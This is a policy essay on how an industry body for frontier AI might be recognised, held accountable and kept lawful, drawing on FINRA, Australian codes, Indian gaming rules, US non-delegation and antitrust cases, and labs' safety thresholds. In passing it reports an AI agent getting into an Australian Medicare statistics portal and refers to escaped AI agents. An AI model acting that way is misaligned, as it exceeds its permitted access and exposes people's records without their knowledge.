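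Open release also makes it harder for one body to represent every developer. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released his latest model openly. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall it. So even if Zhipu joined a body that promised to withdraw dangerous models on request, the company could not keep that promise for a model it had already published.

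Other organisations could also claim to speak for parts of the industry. The AI Alliance, which lists more than 200 member organisations, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, has set up a trade association to press governments and industry to support open-source AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Little Tech Association sent its own letter to the administration in July on behalf of more than 200 start-ups, warning that restrictions on foreign models could hand a monopoly to the largest AI companies.

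Any of these has far more members than the Forum, which has six, but the Forum's members develop a far larger share of the most capable models. The choice depends on whether the regulator wants to hear from companies that train frontier models or from the much larger number that build products on them. A law on securing model weights mainly concerns the companies that train models, while a ban on open models would most hurt the companies that build on them. A single recognised body would have to represent the industry on both laws.

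### How voting rules decide what the industry says

If the state chose six firms as members, the body would still need a rule for combining their opinions, and that rule could matter as much as the opinions. For example, the firms might vote by size, with A holding 40 votes, B 25, C 15, D 10, E 6 and F 4, and a position might need 67 of the 100 votes to pass.

A has a veto because the other five members together have only 60 votes, so any position the body presents to regulators as the industry's view is one that A has approved. A and B together have 65 votes, two short of the 67 needed, and any one of the other four can supply the difference. A and B can therefore adopt a position that C, D and E all oppose if they have the support of F, which has 4 votes. If B is opposed, A needs C, D and at least one of the two smallest members.

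If each firm instead has one vote and four of the six must agree, A loses its veto and any three firms can block a proposal. The three smallest, which make up a fifth of the industry by size, can stop a proposal that the other three support. The four smallest can also have the body announce a position that A and B, which make up 65 per cent of the industry, reject. Equal votes suit a body that wants to keep its small members, while votes by size suit one that needs its largest members to carry out what it agrees. A developer outside the body has no say under either rule, although the regulator may apply the result to it.

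How to measure a developer's size is open to argument. Revenue would favour Google and Microsoft, which earn most of their money from businesses other than AI. Spending on training is closer to what a safety regulator cares about, but companies keep those figures secret. Any measure would also need frequent revision, because one successful model can change a developer's position within a year.

These choices could have decided the industry's official position on the slowdown. The Forum's board has one representative from each member company. If it had voted in September under a four-of-six rule, and the companies had followed their leaders' public statements, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have voted in favour and Meta against, leaving Amazon and Microsoft to decide the result. Musk supported a slowdown, but xAI was not a member and would have had no vote.

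The losers of the vote could have resigned instead of complying. Supporters of a slowdown can also depart from a shared position. Fladgate reported in its September round-up that Anthropic had decided not to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, although most leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had given the institute such access for about two years. If an industry body had promised the British government early access on everyone's behalf, it would have had to explain why one of the strongest advocates of outside testing had not kept the promise.

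### How regulators have tested the claim to represent

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner can register an association's code on harmful material only if she is satisfied that the association represents the relevant section of the online industry. The Act divides the industry into eight sections, among them social media, messaging, search engines, app stores and equipment suppliers, so no association has to represent all of it.

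Six associations shared the drafting: DIGI, the Communications Alliance, the Interactive Games and Entertainment Association, the software group BSA, the Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association and the Consumer Electronics Suppliers Association. Their first set of codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. In June 2023 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered five of the eight codes. She held back the code for search engines because Google and Microsoft had begun adding generative AI to search after drafting started. The associations rewrote it to cover AI, and she registered it that September.

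Inman Grant refused the other two drafts because their safeguards were too weak. One covered messaging, email and similar services, and the other covered a broad group of websites, apps and online storage. The drafts did not firmly commit email providers, some messaging services and online file stores to look for child abuse images that the authorities had already identified. She then wrote binding standards for both sections of the industry, and these took effect in December 2024. The standards also cover some generative AI services and platforms that distribute AI models.

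The associations had passed the test of representation and still produced codes that failed the public. The codes may well have failed because the associations represented their members faithfully, since companies that did not want to scan stored files had little reason to let their association promise it. The commissioner could impose a standard without the associations' consent. A registered code also applies to every company in its section, whether or not the company belongs to the association that drafted it. An Australian frontier regulator could borrow both features, but it would first have to define the section, which the government's November announcement left open, as Piper Alderman noted.

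In April 2023 India amended its rules for online companies so that self-regulatory bodies could decide which real-money online games were permissible. To be recognised, a body had to have members who represented the gaming industry, but it also had to operate at arm's length from them. Its directors had to include a representative of players, as well as experts in education, mental health and child protection. The government could recognise several such bodies, and the new duties on gaming companies would begin only three months after it had recognised at least three.

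The Indian government never recognised a self-regulatory body for online gaming, so the main duties in its rules never took effect. The All India Gaming Federation and other industry groups applied, but Indian newspapers reported in early 2024 that officials considered the applicants too close to the gaming companies and planned to regulate the industry themselves. In August 2025 Parliament banned online games played for money, and ministers cited addiction and financial ruin among players.

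The applicants' failure is understandable, because the organisations best able to show that they represented the gaming companies were the ones those companies had founded and funded, which made independence hard to prove. A body for frontier AI would face the same difficulty sooner, because each of its five or six large members would provide a large part of its income. India's rules also made protection for players depend on recognising three bodies, so when no suitable body appeared, players went without that protection.

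China has gone furthest towards one body per field. Under 1989 rules on social organisations, revised in 1998, officials could refuse to register an association if another already did similar work in the same area. A new association also needed a sponsor, usually a government department, which then supervised it. Established associations did not have to compete for members, and their sponsors had a large say in who ran them. Some were close to being government offices. When the government closed its metals industry bureau in 2001, the China Iron and Steel Association took over much of the bureau's work.

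For *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), the political scientist Scott Kennedy interviewed executives, association staff and officials in the steel, consumer electronics and software industries. He found that large companies very often lobbied officials directly and that the influence of associations varied a good deal between industries. Official status had given the associations a nominal monopoly on representing their industries, but the companies that mattered most to policy did not depend on them. A designated body for AI could easily end up the same way, with OpenAI and Google calling ministers directly while smaller developers had to go through the association.

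Beijing later relaxed the system. A national plan in 2013 let trade associations register without a sponsor and encouraged more than one in the same industry, which Guangdong province had already tried. From 2015 another programme separated associations from government departments in staffing, finances and premises. But the Communist Party kept its own organisations inside them, and officials could still use the rule against similar associations to refuse an applicant, so associations gained more freedom from particular ministries than from the state.

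The closest Chinese counterpart to an industry body for frontier AI is the AI Industry Alliance, which Chinese companies and research institutes formed in 2017 under the guidance of several government departments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its secretariat. In December 2024 the Alliance gathered safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be open about what the models can and can't do. The companies signed individually, as Western developers do.

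Foreign regulators could use the Alliance to reach many Chinese developers at once. But the Alliance is run from an institute of the industry ministry, so it would be unlikely to tell them if DeepSeek disagreed with the ministry about, for example, export controls on AI. It roughly fits Schmitter's concept of state corporatism, with wide coverage of Chinese developers and limited freedom for them to dissent. An Australian official who wanted DeepSeek's own view would have to ask DeepSeek, and even then might not get a frank answer.

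### People who do not build AI

Most people affected by frontier AI don't work for a developer, and many have never chosen to use a developer's products. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, the health officials responsible for the portal were not involved as customers. Whole countries are in a similar position. TechCentral pointed out that Hassabis's framework gives no African government, including South Africa's, a voice in the body that would decide which models reach them. It also reported a warning from Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, that a process confined to developers would serve their needs and let governments look active without achieving much.

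An industry body can't represent the public in any strict sense. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished being authorised to act for others from acting in their interests in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Developers can authorise an association by joining it and voting for its board. The public has no such vote, so an industry body can at most act in the public's interest without being asked.

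Supporters of a single body mostly propose independent directors to represent outsiders. Hassabis would give them a majority, and FINRA's board already has more public governors than industry ones. Such directors can stop a board from approving something that plainly harms outsiders, and their reputations give them a reason to try. But if the companies choose the directors, they will tend to choose people they find reasonable. The computer scientists Hassabis has in mind would know a great deal about deceptive models but less about what a hospital clerk or a translator could lose from AI.

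Zuckerberg argues that developers have good reasons to protect the public without anyone representing it, because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause. These incentives protect paying customers reasonably well, since customers can go elsewhere. They give much less protection to someone whose records an agent exposes without their knowledge, because that person had no product to stop buying and may never find out whom to sue.

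A more modest and better defence is that an industry body need not speak for the public, because ministers and legislators already do. It needs only to speak honestly for developers, and the government can weigh its views against others. This is persuasive as long as officials do hear those other views. It does not justify making the body the main channel for advice on AI, because patients' groups, unions and foreign governments are not represented in it.

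Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has to maintain a consumer panel that can criticise its policies, and separate panels for the firms it regulates, including one for smaller firms. An AI regulator could do the same, and a panel for smaller developers would let companies like Cohere be heard without depending on votes weighted by size. The consumer panel would need its own money for technical staff. Otherwise, a member who wanted to dispute a developer's account of how it tests models for deception would have to rely on the regulator's engineers or the developer's.

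## Who could hold the body to account

A consumer panel can criticise an industry body, but it cannot overrule the body, replace its leaders or penalise it for a mistake. Members, the regulator and the courts each have some of those powers. The public has none of them directly, though it can embarrass the people who have them if it finds out what the body has been doing.

Members control a voluntary association through its board, its budget and the threat to leave. They have reason to use these controls when the body wastes money or misstates their views, but not when it does something that suits them and harms others. If SAFA wrote an incident-reporting rule that left out escapes causing no financial loss, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have little reason to object, and a patient whose records an agent had read would have no vote. Compulsory membership also removes the threat to leave,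 so a small developer that loses an argument can only complain to the regulator.

A regulator can have much more control than that. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a private non-profit that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. Congress set it up in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron discredited the accounting profession's own system of review. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. It removed the chairman in 2021, and in 2025 a new head of the SEC asked the next chair to resign. Both came soon after a new president took office. If AI had a similar board, officials who had quarrelled with Anthropic could end up choosing the people who test its models.

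The regulator's control also depends on its power to punish the companies. Amodei has compared outside evaluators inside AI laboratories to bank examiners. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank examiners matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. A public agency can also question the testers. According to aicentral's *Incumbent Advantage*, the FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and it planned to compel testimony from METR, which had audited several of their incidents.

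### Who can go to court

A developer punished by the body would have the clearest route to court, and outsiders would find it much harder to sue. American appeals courts have given FINRA and the stock exchanges absolute immunity from private damages claims over their regulatory work. An investor who lost money to a dishonest broker cannot recover it from FINRA, even by proving that its inspectors were careless. If Congress copied that arrangement for AI, a hospital attacked with a model the body had approved could not sue the body for damages.

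The hospital could still sue the developer, unless the pass itself became a defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a catheter that had burst in his artery, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the device barred his claims under state law. In a second essay on slowing development, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. A legislature that agrees should say so in the statute, because the Court based its ruling on a clause in the law on medical devices.

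English courts can review the decisions of a private body that does a public job. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the decisions of the Takeover Panel, which then policed company takeovers without statutory power.

Australia has a less reassuring precedent. At the end of the 1990s AWB, a company owned by wheat growers, had an effective monopoly on bulk wheat exports, because a public authority could not let anyone else export without the approval of an AWB subsidiary. The subsidiary repeatedly refused approval to a rival, NEAT Domestic Trading, which went to court. In 2003 a majority of the High Court of Australia held that courts could not review the refusals under the usual judicial review statute, partly because the subsidiary was a private company with commercial interests. In 2006 an official inquiry found that AWB had paid about A$290 million in disguised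 kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. Parliament ended the monopoly in 2008. If Australia gave an industry body a veto over AI releases, the law would need to make clear that courts could review its decisions.

### The American limit on private power

In the United States, a developer could challenge the body's powers as well as its individual decisions. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, American courts limit how far Congress can give public power to private organisations. The doctrine dates from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), which concerned a 1935 statute. The statute let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, and made the agreement binding on the other mines. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to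 private persons whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business.

Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new law, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the producers worked under its supervision. The 1937 law covered much the same industry and many of the same companies as the earlier one, but it gave the commission the final decision.

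The doctrine then received little attention until Congress put horse racing under a private regulator. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes and enforces rules on doping and track safety, under the supervision of the FTC. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement because the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. Within weeks Congress let the FTC change or repeal the Authority's rules on its own initiative.

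Appeals courts then disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit accepted the amended law in 2023, reasoning that the FTC could use its new power to make the Authority get permission before acting against anyone. The Eighth Circuit also refused to block the law. But in July 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional, because it could investigate people and bring cases against them without the FTC's approval.

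FINRA faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage. FINRA had accused Alpine of breaking an earlier order thousands of times and had started a fast-track procedure that could expel it before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before that review. A brokerage cannot survive expulsion for long, so Alpine might have closed before it could win at the SEC. The court let FINRA continue the proceedings and did not rule on Alpine's wider challenge to its powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case, which left the rest of the dispute with the trial court.

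The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine itself later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit runs the fund and estimates each quarter how much money it will need. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the resulting charge takes effect. Six of the nine justices upheld the system because the non-profit was subordinate to the FCC, which had to follow the statute and kept the power to decide. Three days later the Court vacated the appeals courts' horse-racing decisions and told those courts to reconsider the cases in light of its ruling.

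*Consumers' Research* concerned a company that makes calculations for an agency. It gave only indirect guidance on whether a private body may search premises or shut down a business, which judges had disagreed about in the horse-racing and Alpine cases. A cautious drafter would therefore follow the stricter view. Under that view, a private body may draft rules, run tests and make initial decisions if it is subordinate to a public agency that can change its rules and reverse its decisions before they cause irreparable harm.

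### A compulsory pass for AI models

Hassabis wants his voluntary scheme to become law eventually. SiliconANGLE quoted him as writing that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests had proved themselves. While the scheme is voluntary, the constitutional problem hardly arises, because a developer can ignore a bad result. Once the law requires a pass, a private body that fails a model is doing something close to what FINRA tried to do to Alpine, because a six-month delay can make a frontier model obsolete and a start-up with only one model might not last that long.

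A statute could meet the test if it gave an agency three powers. One is the power to rewrite the test protocol, which the agency would need to adopt as its own rule. Letting the protocol take effect unless it contradicted the statute would repeat the mistake Congress made with horse racing.

The agency would also have to decide whether a model may go on sale. The body could run the tests and recommend refusal, but an official would sign the order after hearing the developer's objections. The agency would need a short deadline, and the drafter would have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. The FCC's 14-day rule suggests that courts may accept an agency's silence as approval of a routine figure. If a missed deadline banned the model, the private body would in practice have made the decision alone, but if it allowed the release, a dangerous model could go on sale because the agency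 was short of staff.

Finally, the agency would have to control enforcement. It could require the body to get permission before demanding documents or opening a case, as the Sixth Circuit suggested for horse racing. Waiting for permission would slow an investigation of an escaped AI agent, when hours might matter. The agency could approve some emergency steps in advance, such as an order to preserve logs, and keep the power to cancel them.

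The body's membership would raise another problem. In 2016 the D.C. appeals court struck down a law that let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write binding standards for the freight railways it shared tracks with. The judges held that giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors violated due process. Meta could make the same complaint if a board controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set a compulsory test. The majority of independent directors that Hassabis proposes would weaken that complaint considerably.

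These safeguards protect developers much better than they protect the public. A company whose model fails has a reason to appeal and the lawyers to do it. If the body passes a model it should have failed, nobody outside may know enough to object, and American courts generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to act. So the agency would have to examine some passes on its own initiative, as well as the failures that companies appeal. To do that properly, it would need engineers who can repeat the tests. Courts mainly ask whether the agency has the legal power to overrule the private body, so an agency with that power but no engineers could satisfy a judge and still approve whatever the body sends it.

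### Bargaining over drug fees

Even a capable agency with the final say may settle a matter privately with the industry before it formally decides. American drug regulation is a long-standing example. Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act has let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their medicines. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the two main associations of drug companies, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization.

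The talks cover how much the companies will pay and what the FDA will do in return. The results go into a commitment letter, which covers things like how quickly reviewers answer questions and how often they meet applicants. The best-known target is to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. Associations of generic drug makers and medical device makers negotiate their own separate agreements.

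Congress has written rules for these negotiations. Before they start, the FDA must invite public comments, hold a public meeting and publish the comments it receives. During the talks it must meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month. It must publish minutes of every negotiating meeting with the industry, including the substantive proposals and any significant disagreements. It then publishes its recommendations, holds another public meeting and sends the final version to Congress. The current programme ends in September 2027, and talks about its replacement began in 2025.

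The patient and consumer groups meet officials monthly, apart from the industry. They can say what they want, but they are not present when the FDA trades a faster deadline for more money. The published minutes are usually short summaries that record that the two sides discussed a proposal, but not who gave way or why. Congress gets a finished package shortly before the money runs out. If it rejects the package or delays too long, the FDA may have to lay off reviewers, so legislators tend to pass it and attach other health measures.

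Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen argue that an agency should not negotiate its targets with the companies it regulates. Some research supports their worry about deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and drugs that reach the deadline may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The finding is still a reason to be careful about promising to finish safety reviews by a fixed date.

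Defenders of the fees point out that before them, companies and patients, including people with AIDS, complained that the FDA took years to review drugs that might help patients. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees paid for many of the extra reviewers. Defenders add that the targets commit the FDA to a date for its answer but leave the answer to its scientists, and that Congress can change anything the FDA and industry agree on.

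The FDA's fees did pay for needed staff, as their defenders say, and a levy on AI developers could do the same. But the record also shows that publication rules do little if they miss the central part of a negotiation. An AI regulator whose salaries came from five companies would face a stronger temptation to accommodate them than the FDA does with its hundreds of payers. Suppose developers offered to double the levy if the agency finished every safety review in 30 days. The public would need to know the terms of the offer while it could still object, and minutes recording only a "discussion of review timelines" would not reveal them. Someone who does not pay the levy would also need to be present when officials responded.

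### Joint lobbying and private agreements

Developers may lobby together for almost any law. In the 1950s a group of railways paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they want to hurt a rival. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore jointly ask Congress to make every developer pass a safety test, even if they hope it will hurt Meta.

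That protection doesn't extend to everything a private standards body does. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that carries wiring through buildings, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. The steel companies argued that this was lobbying, since many governments adopt the code as law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had an economic interest in the result. SAFA's founders would face the same risk if they used its benchmarks to keep out developers of open models.

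In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice issued a joint statement that companies could exchange technical information about cyber threats without much antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this to AI companies sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. The risk rises if AI companies discuss training budgets or release dates, because competitors normally decide those separately.

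An agreement to slow down is the hardest case. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Agreements to fix prices or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", without that weighing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could fall into that category, since it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

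Safety might not justify restricting competition even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for buyers, and only Congress can make exceptions.

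Felstead applies the point to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer pauses, the others learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company can be sure that its rivals will stop too. A formal contract would give them that assurance, but it creates a legal problem because, as Felstead points out, the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also evidence of the agreement. An intermediate version, in which each company signs only with a common auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

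### The request for a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, responded at Georgetown University three days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. He said that companies asking for both were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers.

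Some of Ferguson's political opponents agreed that no exemption was necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said competition law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security, so nobody needs permission for it.

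The Department of Justice took a softer line than Ferguson but did not offer an exemption. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, had said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who by then headed the division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting, but none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* also reported that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. The department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but on a different subject, how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use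 of AI*, 2026).

The companies disagreed about whether they needed a legal exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. But in early October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Both positions make sense, because Lehane was talking about conversations, which are mostly lawful already, while a slowdown would need an agreement about when to build and release products. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" makes the request sound smaller than the plan it was meant to allow.

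For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted competition experts it had chosen from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. Another worried that a formal exemption would soon be out of date, whereas officials can withdraw guidance.

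Guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but it has a serious weakness for an agreement to slow development. A letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Existing statutes help only in part. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes this point about the law that protects some joint research. A general counsel who had read the engineers' case would hesitate to rely on a letter for an agreement to hold back the company's main product.

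Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A body that applied the threshold under close public supervision would also be in a stronger legal position than a private club. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state board, made up mostly of practising dentists, that had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board claimed states' immunity from federal competition law, but the Supreme Court refused it because no state official actively supervised the board. If California, for example, gave a developer-run body power over releases, the state would have to supervise the body's decisions as well as appoint its board. The rules on private delegation and competition therefore both favour a design in which public officials take responsibility for the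 restriction.

### Capture by the leading firms

Ferguson's objection would apply even to a carefully drafted waiver, because a lawful rule can still favour the companies that helped write it. If testing cost $50 million a year, that would be one per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion and half for one that takes in $100 million. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

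Aicentral applies a similar argument to the White House accord. The signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If the commitments became law, the signatories would already comply, but smaller companies would have to set all of this up from scratch. This danger is plausible, but independent audits would be a sensible requirement whoever proposed them.

Critics also doubt the independence of the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The connection is indirect and proves nothing about METR's findings, but it does show how closely connected the field is. According to 李, the people SAFA's planners considered as scientific advisers included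 Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's own testing centre.

That overlap is also a problem for public regulation. An agency that wants people who understand frontier models will have to hire them from the laboratories, and many will expect to go back. Proposals for direct regulation have drawn the same accusation of self-interest. When Amodei asked for a federal agency in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. David Sacks had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025, according to Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere,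 but sincere people can also support rules that happen to exclude their competitors.

The classic account of capture is about public agencies. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites George Stigler, an economist who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new company into the main American airline routes since its creation in 1938. A federal agency was keeping out the airlines' competitors, so they didn't need a private body to do it. The FAA's dependence on Boeing is a more recent example of capture.

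So neither the choice of a public agency nor large companies' support for a rule settles whether the industry has captured regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that people often allege capture without much evidence. They would ask the accuser to show what the public interest requires, that the policy departs from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the departure. By that standard, the details of an AI law matter more than its supporters. The FRONTIER Act would put its heaviest duties on the very largest developers, so it would do little to protect them from smaller competitors. A compulsory test with benchmarks chosen by three leading developers would protect those developers much more.

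Public agencies still have an advantage, because outsiders can more easily discover what went wrong and correct it. Airline deregulation in 1978 took away the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes, and Congress later abolished the board. After the 737 MAX crashes, House investigators obtained internal documents from Boeing and the FAA, and Congress tightened the rules on delegated certification in 2020. Congress could also investigate a private body, but ordinary citizens would have less access to its records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, with many exceptions, but it does not apply to FINRA. If a journalist suspected that an AI body modelled on FINRA had made a test easier for one of its funders, they could ask the supervising agency for whatever the body had sent it, but would have no right to the body's own files.

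## What fragmentation costs, and whether one body cures it

Weak public scrutiny might be worth accepting if a single body ended the confusion that officials and developers complain about. People usually call this confusion fragmentation, meaning that several organisations deal with the same companies, or the same danger, without a common position, vocabulary or set of demands. They use the word for three different problems, and one industry body could not solve them all.

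The most visible problem is overlapping associations. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, and is helping to set up SAFA. An official who consults all four hears from Google four times, each time alongside different members. Google can also support cautious technical advice through one association while paying another to fight a bill based on that advice. A single recognised body would end this, provided officials refused to deal with the others.

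Companies also use incompatible terms and thresholds for danger. An industry body could fix that by setting standards, but not by lobbying alone.

Finally, regulators ask for different things. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU's AI Act. Their reporting deadlines still differ. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. If one developer's agent disrupted hospitals in Los Angeles, New York and Paris, the developer would have to meet three deadlines.

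*Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay on global AI governance, cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that a patchwork of national AI standards is already raising the cost of doing business. A common incident form would reduce that cost, but an industry body could not change the reporting deadlines, which legislatures and regulators set. It could lobby for a common deadline, presumably the longest.

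### One risk in three safety frameworks

Incompatible thresholds are easiest to see in AI that speeds up AI development, a risk that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets a threshold that is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company's AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

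OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind also has two, one for acceleration and one for full automation.

| Company and level | What reaches the level | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or progress doubles in speed | Publishes a risk report that an outside expert reviews, and logs and monitors its own AI development |
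| OpenAI, High | AI gives every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Tightens security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI does the research by itself, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halts development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Reviews a safety case |
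| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Reviews a safety case and applies stronger security |

A safety case is a detailed argument that a company has reduced a risk to a manageable level. Google DeepMind used to require one only before launching a model publicly. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach these research levels. An April 2026 update added lower warning levels in some areas.

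If AI made research at all three companies exactly twice as fast, Anthropic would have reached its threshold. OpenAI would probably have reached High but would still be far from Critical, which needs a fivefold increase in speed. Whether Google DeepMind had reached its threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. The same speedup would bring in an outside reviewer at Anthropic, extra security at OpenAI and possibly an internal review at Google DeepMind.

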